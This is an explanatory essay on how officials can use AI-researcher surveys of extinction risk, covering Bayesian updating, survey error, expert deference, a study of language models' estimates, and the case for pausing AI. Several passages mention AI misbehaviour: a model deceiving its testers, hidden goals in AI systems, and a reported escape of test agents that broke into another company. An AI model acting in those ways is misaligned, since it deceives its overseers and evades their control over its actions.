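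The method is less helpful for producing a new starting figure. Take two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's judgment is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief is about 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn admits this is an important shortcoming. The method doesn't favor skeptics either, because high ignorance makes a catastrophe look very plausible, and Lohn thinks this might lead governments to act more aggressively.

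In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates also objects to single numbers. His best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, but he would rather present the whole distribution, which shows that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. The distribution is useful, but an official who has to decide today still needs an average. If the risk had a 75% chance of being 1% and a 25% chance of being 30%, it would probably be 1%, but the expected loss would match a risk of about 8%.

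Finally, officials could look for policies that are sound anywhere in the range. *AI as Normal Technology* lists many, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, rules for reporting harmful incidents, and more technical expertise in government. Restricting access to dangerous biological materials is another, since it works against terrorists whether or not they use AI. Governments should start with these policies, which they can adopt without first settling the probability of extinction. But a policy that is sound at every level of risk may still be insufficient at high levels. Whistleblower protection is a good idea whether the risk is 0.1% or 50%, but at 50% hardly anyone would think it was enough.

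### Which decisions need a number

A risk researcher commenting on a post by Marcus suggests starting from the decision. Probability matters because people who think the risk is higher will accept larger sacrifices to reduce it. The first step is therefore to find the probability at which the decision would change. If every credible estimate is on the same side of that threshold, nobody needs a more precise figure.

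In a simple case, a catastrophe would cause a loss L, and a measure would cost C and remove a share r of the risk. The measure is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above C / (r × L). The figures below are invented, with L set at $1,000 trillion.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worthwhile if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research program | $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
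| Strict safety testing | $1 trillion | 5% | 2% |
| Sweeping restrictions | $20 trillion | 20% | 10% |

The research program passes even on the superforecasters' 0.38%, so their dispute with the AI researchers doesn't affect it. Safety testing passes on the ESPAI median of 10% but fails on the answers of 1% or less that a quarter of respondents gave. The threshold for the restrictions is exactly the median, so a small change in the estimate would reverse that decision, and no survey can measure the risk that precisely. The size of the loss is also a guess, and doubling it would halve all three thresholds.

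ESPAI doesn't estimate what share of the risk a measure would remove, which matters as much as the total risk. Gowers gives an example that doesn't require knowing the total. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million, whether the probability fell from 10% to 9.9% or from 1% to 0.9%. But the size of the reduction is at least as hard to estimate as the total. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that it isn't clear what to compare a safety measure with, since companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

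A government that divides a fixed budget between dangers, such as advanced AI and pandemics, has to compare the risks. An official who refuses to estimate either one still compares them implicitly by choosing how to split the money. A survey average is a defensible starting point for that comparison, as long as the estimate for pandemics isn't based on much better evidence.

Rules that take effect only under stated conditions require less agreement about the size of the risk. For example, a legislature could decide now that companies must stop training a system if it escapes its test environment. Legislators would have to agree on what counts as an escape and who checks for one, but those who put the risk at 1% and those who put it at 25% could vote for the same rule.

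## How much evidence should it take to depart from a survey estimate?

An official who starts from a 10% chance of an extinction-level outcome and wants to end at 1% needs evidence that is 11 times more probable if no such outcome is coming than if one is. To go from 10% to 50%, she needs evidence that is nine times more probable if it is coming. Optimists and pessimists would therefore both need strong evidence if the 10% deserved full trust, but it doesn't, because the respondents may share errors that a bigger sample can't remove and because they answered in December 2024.

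### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the probability that something happens with the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9, and 1% means 1/99. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in this form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Going from odds of 1/9 to 1/99 means dividing by 11, and going from 1/9 to 1/1 means multiplying by 9.

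| New estimate | Strength of evidence needed from 10% | Strength of evidence needed from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (the superforecasters' median) | 29 against | 14 against |
| 1% | 11 against | 5.2 against |
| 25% | 3 in favor | 6.3 in favor |
| 50% | 9 in favor | 19 in favor |
| 90% | 81 in favor | 171 in favor |

Someone who starts from the 2023 median of 5% needs about half as much evidence to reach 1% as someone who starts from the 2024 median of 10%, and about twice as much to reach 50%. A shift in about one answer in 25 was enough to double the median between those rounds, so any burden of proof based on it is imprecise.

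Evidence with a ratio of 11 may also bear on only part of an estimate. Suppose researchers invent a test for hidden goals in AI systems. Systems with hidden goals pass it 8% of the time and systems without them pass 88% of the time, so a pass has a ratio of 11 against hidden goals. Assume, generously, that one pass is equally strong evidence about all future systems. An official who thinks hidden goals account for half of her 10% would still have learned nothing about the other five points, which might come from engineered viruses or a war between states. Her total would fall to about 5.7%, or to 5.3% if the test were perfect.

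Evidence about a single danger can raise the total risk much more than it can lower it. A ratio of 17 in favor of a catastrophe through hidden goals would raise the same official's estimate to 50%. To lower the total substantially, optimists therefore need evidence that applies to every danger at once, such as signs that AI progress is about to stall or that governments respond well to early accidents.

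A common argument for low estimates is that AI has not caused a catastrophe so far. Suppose that a catastrophe, if one is coming, is equally likely to happen in each of the next 75 years. The chance that the first year is quiet is then 74/75 if a catastrophe is coming and 1 if it isn't, so one quiet year gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.01 against a catastrophe. It would take about 68 quiet years to reach a ratio of 11. Quiet years with today's weaker systems should count for even less.

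### How firm is the starting point?

Everything so far treats the 10% estimate as exact, but it makes more sense to treat the survey as a measurement with its own error, like a thermometer reading.

Errors in small probabilities are easiest to handle in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale 50% is 0, 25% is −1.1, 10% is −2.2 and 1% is −4.6, and multiplying the odds by some number always moves the estimate by the same distance. Each respondent's answer can then be written as

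answer = θ + b + e,

where θ is the log-odds that the available evidence really supports, b is an error that all the respondents share, and e is the individual's own error. Individual errors come from carelessness, mood and private opinions. Shared errors come from the wording of the question, from who replied, and from the articles and arguments that most people in the field have read.

If the individual errors have a standard deviation of σ (a measure of spread: about two thirds of errors are smaller than one standard deviation) and the shared error has a standard deviation of τ, then the average of n answers has an error of

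√(τ² + σ²/n).

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. The quartiles Hanania gives for 2024, 1% and 25%, are 3.5 units apart in log-odds. The quartiles of a bell curve are 1.35 standard deviations apart, so σ is about 2.6. This is rough, because the answers spread further below the median than above it. There is no direct measurement of τ, so the table uses an assumed value of 1.

| Respondents | Error without shared error | Error with a shared error of 1 |
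|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 1.03 |
| 1,489 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

If all errors were individual, going from 100 respondents to the 1,489 who answered in 2024 would cut the error by almost three quarters. With a shared error of 1, it cuts the total error by only 3%. Around an estimate of 10%, an individual error of 0.07 gives a range of 9.4% to 10.6%, while a shared error of 1 gives a range of about 4% to 23%. A poll's usual margin of error covers only the individual error.

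An assumed error between 1 and 2 in log-odds seems reasonable. Medians of 5% and 10% on two similar ESPAI questions differ by 0.75. The AI specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% differ by 2.1, so the choice of group can matter more than an assumed error of 1. The framing effect in the survey of the public was about 13, and anyone who expects researchers to be that sensitive to wording should ignore their estimate altogether.

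On the same figures, if seven people had unrelated errors of 2.6, the average of their estimates would have an error of about 1. A survey with a shared error of 1 is therefore about as accurate as seven independent respondents, even if thousands of people take part, and one with a shared error of 2 is less accurate than two independent respondents.

### Combining the survey with another estimate

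Suppose an official's own analysis, done without looking at the survey, gives a risk of 1%. If she trusts the two estimates equally, she can average their log-odds. The average of the survey's −2.2 and her −4.6 is −3.4, which is a risk of about 3.2%.

If she thinks that one is more reliable, she should weight each by 1 divided by its squared error. Say the survey has an error of 2 and her analysis an error of 1. The survey gets a weight of 1/4 and the analysis a weight of 1, so the survey provides a fifth of the result:

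0.2 × (−2.2) + 0.8 × (−4.6) = −4.1, or about 1.6%.

If the two errors are swapped, the answer is 6.4%. All these inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real errors. But the calculation shows that somebody who keeps to 1% after seeing the survey must believe it is almost worthless compared with their own analysis.

It also relaxes the requirement for a ratio of 11. An analysis that deserves as much trust as the survey moves the odds only by a factor of 3.3, the square root of 11. To justify going all the way to 1%, the official would need an argument that still leads to 1% after she has allowed for the chance that the argument is wrong.

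People tend to overestimate that chance. The survey's respondents also had their own views, yet their answers typically differ by 2.6 units. If the official's analysis is no more reliable than one of theirs, and the survey has an error of 1 unit, she should move only from 10% to 7.5%.

(An ordinary average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, not 3.2%. It is the right one to use if she thinks that either the survey or her analysis is correct and can't tell which. The log-odds method suits two imperfect measurements of the same thing. Even then, 3.2% is the middle of a wide range, and averaging over that range gives about 4%, the better figure for calculating an expected loss.)

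### More information or better judgment

Whether an official's private reasons justify departing from the survey estimate depends on why she was deferring to the researchers. In *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes an expert who has more information from one who is better at working out what information implies.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a usable rule for this. He normally adopts his local weather forecaster's probability of rain because he thinks she has all the information he has and more, and reasons well from it. Suppose she gives a 5% chance of rain but doesn't know that he has been seeding the clouds. He should then adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5% or ignore her. If P′ stands for her probabilities, H for rain and X for his extra information, his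 probability should be P′(H | X) instead of P′(H). Elga calls an adviser treated this way a "guru".

If AI researchers know more than an official does, she may depart from their estimate when she has information they lacked, such as a classified report on a cyberattack. If they instead have better judgment, she can still use the report, but should try to work out what they would conclude from it. She gains nothing in either case by rereading arguments they have already heard and finding them weak, because she learns nothing new and her opinion of the arguments counts only to the extent that her judgment is as good as theirs.

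Finding out what respondents knew is hard. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a review of the theory, lists information that experts and decision-makers have in common as one of the problems in using advice. Suppose an official reads about an experiment in which a model deceived its testers and doubles her estimate of the odds of a catastrophe. If the experiment dates from early 2024, most ESPAI respondents could have known about it, so their 10% already reflects it and she has counted it twice. An optimist who lowers the figure because laboratories have safety teams makes the same mistake.

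Suppose researchers are only as good as the official at judging extinction risk, not better. Elga argues that you should give an equally competent adviser's conclusion the same weight as your own. He acknowledges the awkward consequence that with 99 such advisers, your own careful thought counts for one part in a hundred, and you might as well send out a poll. With 1,489 respondents, it would count for almost nothing. But Elga notes that a fuller account would consider how independently the advisers reached their views. If the survey is equivalent to about seven independent judgments, the official's own view counts for about an eighth.

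It may be reasonable to defer to AI researchers on extinction even though they have no record of accuracy on it. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, thinks policymakers can reasonably defer to experts whose probabilities don't match how often things happen, because we know such experts are imperfect but not in which direction they err. A known direction of error is therefore a good reason to depart from their estimates. AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics gave dates that were much too late, but their estimates of extinction have no record of erring in either direction. The fact that experts are often wrong therefore supports raising the 10% estimate just as well as lowering it.

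Roussos also shows that nobody can simply adopt each expert's number in turn, because the final estimate would depend on the order. An official who accepted 10% from ESPAI and then 0.38% from superforecasters would end up at 0.38%, but she would end up at 10% if she read the superforecasters first.

### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

All of this assumes a starting estimate of 10%. Many people feel that talk of AI transforming or ending civilization is so outlandish that the estimate should start near zero. Holden Karnofsky examines this reaction, which he says he first had himself, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which also funded ESPAI. He
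 addresses timing rather than extinction, and estimated a more than 10% chance that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress would arrive by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

Karnofsky suggests that calling a claim "too wild" usually means that some simple way of looking at it makes it very unlikely. For example, almost no startups become anything like Google, so a founder who says theirs will be the next Google starts from a low probability and has to show what is different about the company. Karnofsky then looks for the equivalent starting point for AI and finds several, which imply very different burdens of proof.

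The harshest prior applies to Karnofsky's wider claim that there is a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. If humanity's past and future together last between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky argues for the top of that range, partly because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. But going from 1 in 1,000 to 15% still takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 176.

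Another starting point considers only how long people have tried to build human-level AI, how much effort they have invested, and that nobody has succeeded. It resembles the old puzzle of estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow from the number of days it has risen. In the simplest version, after N years of failure, the chance of success within k more years is k / (N + k + 1). AI research began in 1956, so in 2021 the chance of success by 2036 was 15/81, or about 19%. A more careful Open Philanthropy report put it at 8%, with 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Moving from the report's estimates to Karnofsky's own figures requires likelihood ratios of only about 1.3, 6.7 and 8, which ordinary evidence about AI progress could provide.

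Karnofsky is less successful in answering the objection from economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and AI of this kind might mean growth of 100% or more a year. He replies that growth accelerated over most of history and that extrapolating that acceleration gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, but he admits that the objection makes him skeptical of dates before 2036.

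Karnofsky also warns more broadly against rejecting any claim that sounds wild or lacks an expert consensus unless the evidence is overwhelming. He points out that some people presumably will live in the most important century, and this rule would lead them to conclude that they don't. That is true, but the rule would also give the right answer in every other century, possibly 999 times out of 1,000. Karnofsky therefore also needs to argue that missing the one real case would be far worse than a false alarm. This is a good reason to take precautions even if the probability that we live in the most important century is low, but it doesn't raise that probability.

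The essay's most useful lesson for an official reading the survey is that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" applies only after someone has shown that the claim is extraordinary. A critic who wants her to start from a probability of 1 in 1,000 has to defend that number against alternatives, including the 10% estimate from people who know the technology.

### What respondents could not know in December 2024

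The newest ESPAI answers are now two years old, and the events since then are the kind of extra information Elga's rule covers. An official should try to work out what the same researchers would say if they had seen those events. Two events from 2026 serve as examples.

An AI system's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November came decades earlier than researchers had expected, which makes fast progress more likely. By the LEAP experts' estimates, raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% roughly doubles the odds of a catastrophe. If ESPAI respondents think similarly, their 10% estimate would become about 18%.

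The proof is also slight evidence of lower risk, because a system capable of such work did what a mathematician asked of it. Anyone who expected AI at this level to be out of control already should now worry less. But few people expected that, since most warnings concern systems far beyond human ability, so the proof is mainly evidence of higher risk.

The other event is the escape of the AI agents that OpenAI was testing, which broke into the company Hugging Face. Suppose an incident like this by the end of 2026 was 60% likely if AI is going to cause an extinction-level outcome and 30% likely if it isn't. The ratio is 2, so an estimate of 10% again rises to 18%. The mundane explanation of the incident, badly designed training and missing safeguards, raises the second probability. If careless testing makes escapes about equally likely in either case, the ratio is close to 1 and the estimate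 should barely change.

A simple check on such numbers is that if an incident would have doubled the odds, its absence should have lowered them. With probabilities of 60% and 30%, two years without an escape would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.7 and cut the estimate from 10% to 6%. An official who would have stayed at 10% after two quiet years can't consistently go to 18% after an escape. This mistake is easy to make because only escapes get headlines.

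Multiplying the two ratios would give 31%, but that counts some of the same evidence twice, since more capable agents are better at escaping. A move from 10% to below 20% is easier to defend. If the survey's shared error is at least 1, it is larger than this move, and so a bigger problem for estimates of risk than the age of the data. Age matters more for estimates of timing, because a forecast that is two years out of date can mislead anyone planning for the next five years.

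AI Impacts could replace much of this guesswork by repeating its survey with a smaller sample. As the table above shows, 100 respondents give nearly as accurate an estimate as 1,489 once shared error dominates. At a 10% response rate, getting 100 responses would take about 1,000 invitations. If the wording stayed the same, much of the shared error would cancel out in a comparison with 2024, and 100 responses would probably be enough to detect a doubling of the odds. A small survey every few months would be more useful to officials than a large one published two years late.

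### Do 241 language models add anything?

Agreement from another source strengthens an estimate only if that source could have disagreed. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers ESPAI's general question about extinction, word for word. The median answer was 10.0%, the same as the 2024 median among researchers. The models' answers also varied far less than people's, with the middle 90% falling between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers who got the question in 2023.

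The models' agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people answering independently, because language models learn from human writing, which has often repeated the 10% figure since the 2022 survey. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. The models probably couldn't have copied the 2024 result, because half of them came out before March 2026 and AI Impacts published it in September, but they could have learned the same figure from older sources.

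The models were trained on the same articles, so their answers would presumably be about 10% whether the real risk were 1% or 50%. Their agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and shouldn't change anyone's estimate. In the error model, Kauk's 241 answers have very little individual scatter but a very large shared error, so their precision is almost no evidence of accuracy.

Some of the results are harder to explain as copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. This would be new information if the higher estimates reflected something about the models' abilities that people don't know. Kauk considers that possibility but says the data don't establish it. Another possible explanation is that more capable models simply retain more of what people have written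 about the danger. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate, but the highest setting raised the top of its plausible range by 2.7 percentage points compared with a medium one.

Kauk suggests testing whether models' estimates persist when developers withhold published figures from the training data. If models trained without surveys or public warnings still produced an estimate of 10%, their agreement with researchers would be some evidence for that figure. At present, when an official asks a chatbot to check the survey's number, the chatbot is probably repeating it.

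## Do the survey results support a pause in AI development?

No large survey has found a majority of AI researchers in favor of slowing AI development, let alone halting it. The researchers' risk estimates can't show whether a pause would be worthwhile either, because they cover the total danger from AI, not the part a pause would remove.

### The pace researchers prefer

In 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

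| Preferred pace | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 39% | 34% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Slower | 35% | 34% |
| "Much slower" (included in the row above) | 5% | 9% |

(The 2024 figures come from Portfolio. They add up to 97%, and it doesn't explain the rest.)

The share of respondents who preferred slower progress hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, but the proportion of that group who chose "much slower" rose from about one in seven to about one in four. In 2023, more respondents overall chose "much faster" (15.6%) than "much slower". The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is* presents the 2023 answers as responses to whether AI development needs a pause. However, a pause wasn't one of the options, so "much slower" was the closest choice for anyone who wanted a complete halt.

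Both sides can cite a majority from the 2024 figures. Most researchers didn't want a slowdown, since 63% chose the current speed or a faster one. The same share chose the current speed or a slower one, which means most didn't want AI to speed up. These researchers were asked about the speed of December 2024 and haven't been asked again. If progress has accelerated since then, some of the 29% who chose the current speed may now think it too fast.

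AI Impacts also told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This keeps the question simple but removes the concern that dominates the political debate, that a country or company that slows down may fall behind. A researcher could answer "slower" and still oppose every law her own government could pass, because none of them would bind China. The instruction also rules out one motive for answering "faster", since nobody can overtake a rival when all projects speed up together. The "faster" answers presumably reflect the benefits people expect from AI.

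Other surveys have found a similar split. In one reported by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should advance as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. Someone can be happy with today's speed and still disagree with that statement, so the result doesn't show that four in ten support a slowdown.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field asked when people should build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Respondents could choose "never", "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible", or as fast as possible. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". Industry staff were more divided, with 36% preferring rapid development. But both groups were small. Field's percentages are consistent with a total of 86 respondents,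 including 14 in industry and eight in AI safety, so the 36% would be five people.

In Field's survey, preferences about the pace of AI development were correlated with beliefs about whether people can control AI. Respondents rated, from 1 to 5, their agreement that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Those who wanted artificial general intelligence soon averaged 3.4, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted it. Some of the disagreement about pace therefore seems to be about facts, and evidence might reduce it.

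### The Cybernews poll

Only one poll, a small and recent one, found a majority for slowing or stopping. Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between October 1 and 9, 2026. According to Playtech, 39.2% wanted to slow the development of frontier systems, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace.

The percentages fit 102 answers: 40 for slowing, 16 for a halt, 26 for the current pace and 20 for options that Playtech doesn't report. The majority for slowing or halting is therefore 56 people, and it would have disappeared if five of them had answered differently. Even if Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random from the whole field, the true share of researchers who favor one or the other could easily be anywhere from 45% to 65%.

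The poll probably didn't draw its respondents at random. They had to have written or contributed to papers on AI, but preprints counted, so the requirement was looser than ESPAI's. About 44% were from Europe and only 21% from North America, where most of the leading companies are. The poll also took place a month after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, when extinction was in the news almost daily. That could have changed researchers' minds or made the worried ones more willing to take part.

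Headlines about the poll depended on whether the writer combined the respondents who favored slowing AI development with those who favored stopping it. Sandle reported that more than half favored slowing or stopping, while Playtech's headline put the share calling for a slowdown at almost 40%. Only the 16 people who chose a halt clearly supported a pause in the ordinary sense.

Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that just over four in ten respondents to the Cybernews poll gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century. In the 2024 ESPAI, 51% gave at least that chance to an extinction-level outcome. The Cybernews respondents seem no more pessimistic than ESPAI's, yet 55% wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier systems, while 34% in ESPAI preferred slower AI progress. The samples, dates and definitions differ, and someone might want to restrain frontier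 systems while hoping for faster progress in medical AI. Still, a prediction based on the risk estimates alone would have wrongly put support for a slowdown higher in ESPAI.

### Worried researchers who doubt red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, give some reasons why alarm doesn't always lead to support for a halt. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited about AI systems that do AI research. The fear is that such systems could design better and better successors until people could no longer follow or control the process.

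Of the 25, 20 called this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they disagreed about "red lines", which are limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments if an AI system crosses them. One example is a rule that development pauses when AI reaches a given ability.

Their objections were mostly practical. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to prevent. For instance, a score on a coding test is easy to check, but a system could pass the test and be harmless. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the real worry but nearly impossible to measure. A scientist at a frontier company thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare", and some participants said enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

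The other problem with red lines was timing. One former company researcher said that setting them early could hold back useful work, while late ones would be "useless when you actually need them". Another scientist expected AI to pass some thresholds without much consequence, in which case a ban would have been a mistake.

Almost all participants favored transparency measures, such as requiring companies to report how much of their AI research they have automated. Reporting rules would have to come before a pause, because nobody can enforce a pause on systems they don't know about, and half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep their research-capable systems to themselves.

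The interviews are more useful for the reasons participants gave than for the percentages who held each view. Ten participants came through recommendations and professional contacts, some of them from a training program for AI safety researchers, which may explain why so many were worried. Field and colleagues also used a language model to sort the transcripts into positions for their charts.

### The risk a pause would remove

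Like any other safety measure, a pause is worthwhile if

p × r × L > C,

where p is the risk without the pause, r the share of it that the pause removes, L the loss from a catastrophe and C the cost. The surveys estimate only p.

If the risk is 10%, as in the 2024 ESPAI median, a pause that removes a tenth of it would lower the risk by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths avoided, if we count an extinction-level outcome as the death of everyone. If the risk is the superforecasters' 0.38%, the same pause would lower it by 0.038 points and avoid about three million expected deaths, a benefit 26 times smaller.

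Delay also leads to deaths that advanced AI could have prevented. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, for example through better medicine, each year of delay would lead to six million more deaths. For comparison, the table shows the expected number of deaths that a one-year pause would avoid.

| Total risk | Pause removes 1% of it | Pause removes 10% | Pause removes 50% |
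|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.3 million | 3 million | 15 million |
| 1% | 0.8 million | 8 million | 40 million |
| 10% | 8 million | 80 million | 400 million |

An official who believes the superforecasters should still support this pause if it would halve the risk. One who believes the AI researchers should be nearly indifferent if it would remove only a hundredth. (The table leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for a pause, and the economic gains from AI, which would weaken it.)

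The usual argument for a pause is that it gives safety research time to catch up. If researchers have a 5% chance, in any extra year, of finding a method that makes advanced AI safe, a one-year pause would remove 5% of the risk, or half a percentage point if the total risk is 10%. A pause would remove much less if researchers can only make progress by studying models more capable than today's, because those models would not be built during the pause.

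A pause could even increase the risk. Suppose three companies are equally likely to be the first to build a dangerously capable system, and the chance of a catastrophe is 5% if the most careful company is first and 12.5% if either of the others is. The average risk is then 10%, but it rises to 12.5% if only the careful company pauses. In that case r is negative, and a higher estimate of the total risk makes the pause look worse. Quoting 10% in support of a particular pause therefore assumes that that pause would reduce the risk.

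### Jones's model

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has worked out how long a society should accept such a risk in return for economic growth. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), people use AI for some number of years and can then switch it off for good. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate g, and each year brings a probability δ of extinction. They should continue as long as

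g / δ > v,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because extra spending then adds less to their lives while death costs them more.

If AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% annual risk of extinction, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10. That is above 6, so people should start using AI, and they should stop when v reaches 10. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption about how quickly extra money loses its value, this takes 40 years. Survivors are then 55 times richer, but the total risk of extinction over those years is one in three. If extra money loses its value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), people stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer, and the total risk is only about 4%.

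Doubling the estimate of annual risk from 1% to 2% lowers g/δ to 5 and changes the advice from running AI for 40 years to not using it at all. The ESPAI median doubled between 2023 and 2024 because of a small shift in answers.

The model also needs a risk per year, but ESPAI's general question has no time limit, so using an answer in the model requires further assumptions. If a 10% risk is spread over ten years, it is about 1% a year, and the more cautious society stops after four and a half years. If it is spread over a century, it is about 0.1% a year, and the same society continues for about 27 years.

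Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI also cuts death rates, because AI could then save lives as well as end them. However, his model makes stopping easier than it would really be, because it assumes that AI can be stopped everywhere and forever, with nothing lost except growth. The model can therefore help show when to stop if stopping works, but not whether an actual pause would work.

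In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones comes closer to the policy question by asking about the effect of safety spending. American regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million, so reducing everyone's risk of death by one percentage point is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of average output. In most of the cases he considers, it is worth spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce AI's existential risk. But he has to assume how much risk each dollar removes, and he tries a range of values.

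Other economists have used individual experts' estimates instead of surveys. The scenarios in *The Economics of p(doom)* use estimates, ranging from about 0% to nearly 100%, that the campaign group PauseAI has collected on its website. The paper splits each estimate into four component probabilities, which it describes as its own illustrations rather than the views of the people quoted. A reader who sees one of these estimates in an economic model may mistake an expert's guess, used as an input, for a result of the model.

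### What advocates and opponents make of the surveys

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose president is Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The same month, Harari, Harris and Aza Raskin illustrated the 2022 ESPAI result in *The New York Times* by asking whether readers would board an airplane if half of the engineers who built it said there was a 10% chance it would crash.

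Almost nobody would board a plane if engineers doubted its safety, and the analogy with AI is fair in one respect, since the people with doubts are in the same profession as the builders. But a passenger who refuses to board loses only an afternoon and takes a safer flight later. The analogy therefore assumes that waiting does little harm and makes AI safer, which is what supporters and opponents of a pause disagree about. It also leaves out the possibility that other developers may go ahead anyway and expose everyone to the risk.

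Some campaigners put the burden of proof on developers. PauseAI wants an international halt until experts know how to build the most powerful systems safely. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and strong public support for building it.

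If a ban on development stays in place until researchers agree that it is safe, disagreement among them is a reason to keep the ban. Opponents of a pause usually cite the same disagreement as a reason not to start one. ESPAI would be a natural way to check for a consensus, and there clearly isn't one, since 26% of respondents gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 25% chance. But the survey can't settle which side should have to prove its case. That depends on how much worse a catastrophe would be than a long delay, and on who has a right to impose either.

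Supporters and opponents of a pause have both used the same survey results from the start. In 2023 Improve the News, a digest that sets out opposing interpretations of the news, covered a survey in which a third of researchers thought AI could lead to a major catastrophe and nearly three quarters thought it could soon bring revolutionary social change. The digest gave two interpretations, both consistent with the survey. One was that it was time to pause, and the other was that AI was too valuable against problems like climate change to set back.

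Opponents of a pause can also point to what researchers worry about most. A University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 of them and argues, in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that their answers tell "a very different story" from the warnings about extinction. Halting frontier training would do little about deepfakes, which people can make with existing models. But the team also says that its results aren't valuable as predictions, so they can't show that the threat of extinction is small.

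Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts summarized the 2023 results as showing disagreement about the pace of AI development and broad agreement that safety research should get more priority. Advocates of a pause who cite the survey's risk estimates should also mention the disagreement about pace. Opponents who cite that disagreement should mention that most respondents who wanted AI to continue at its current speed or faster were not saying by this that it was safe.

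### Slowing down alone

By September 2026 the heads of the leading companies were asking for a slowdown too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one on September 12, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, according to SMARTmania. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written a few days earlier that racing forward at all costs seemed absurd given the stakes. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the companies think they can't safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone.

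Irving, who has worked at two of these companies, told Reuters that this isn't enough. He thinks the companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, and that they could simply stop.

Whether he is right depends on what the others would do. In the example with three companies, the careful one makes matters worse by pausing alone because the other two carry on as before. The risk could fall if its pause also delayed them, for instance because they had been copying its methods or because the pause led a government to act. ESPAI can't show how the others would respond, since its respondents had to assume that every project slows down equally.

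NDTV reports that 65% of respondents to an AI Policy Institute survey of the American public said US companies should pace AI development even without an agreement with China. The public has no special knowledge of how China would react, but the poll shows that the question is easy enough to ask. Nobody seems to have put it to a large sample of AI researchers.

### Low estimates may assume regulation

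A respondent may give a low estimate of the risk because they expect strict regulation, so a low estimate is not necessarily an argument against a pause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists institutional responses among the assumptions that most affect expert estimates.

Suppose Maria thinks the risk is 1% with strict regulation and 20% without it, and that governments are 80% likely to regulate strictly. Her overall estimate is

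0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%.

Tom thinks the risk is 5% with or without regulation. He and Maria would probably both write 5% in the survey, even though she thinks strict regulation removes 19 percentage points of risk.

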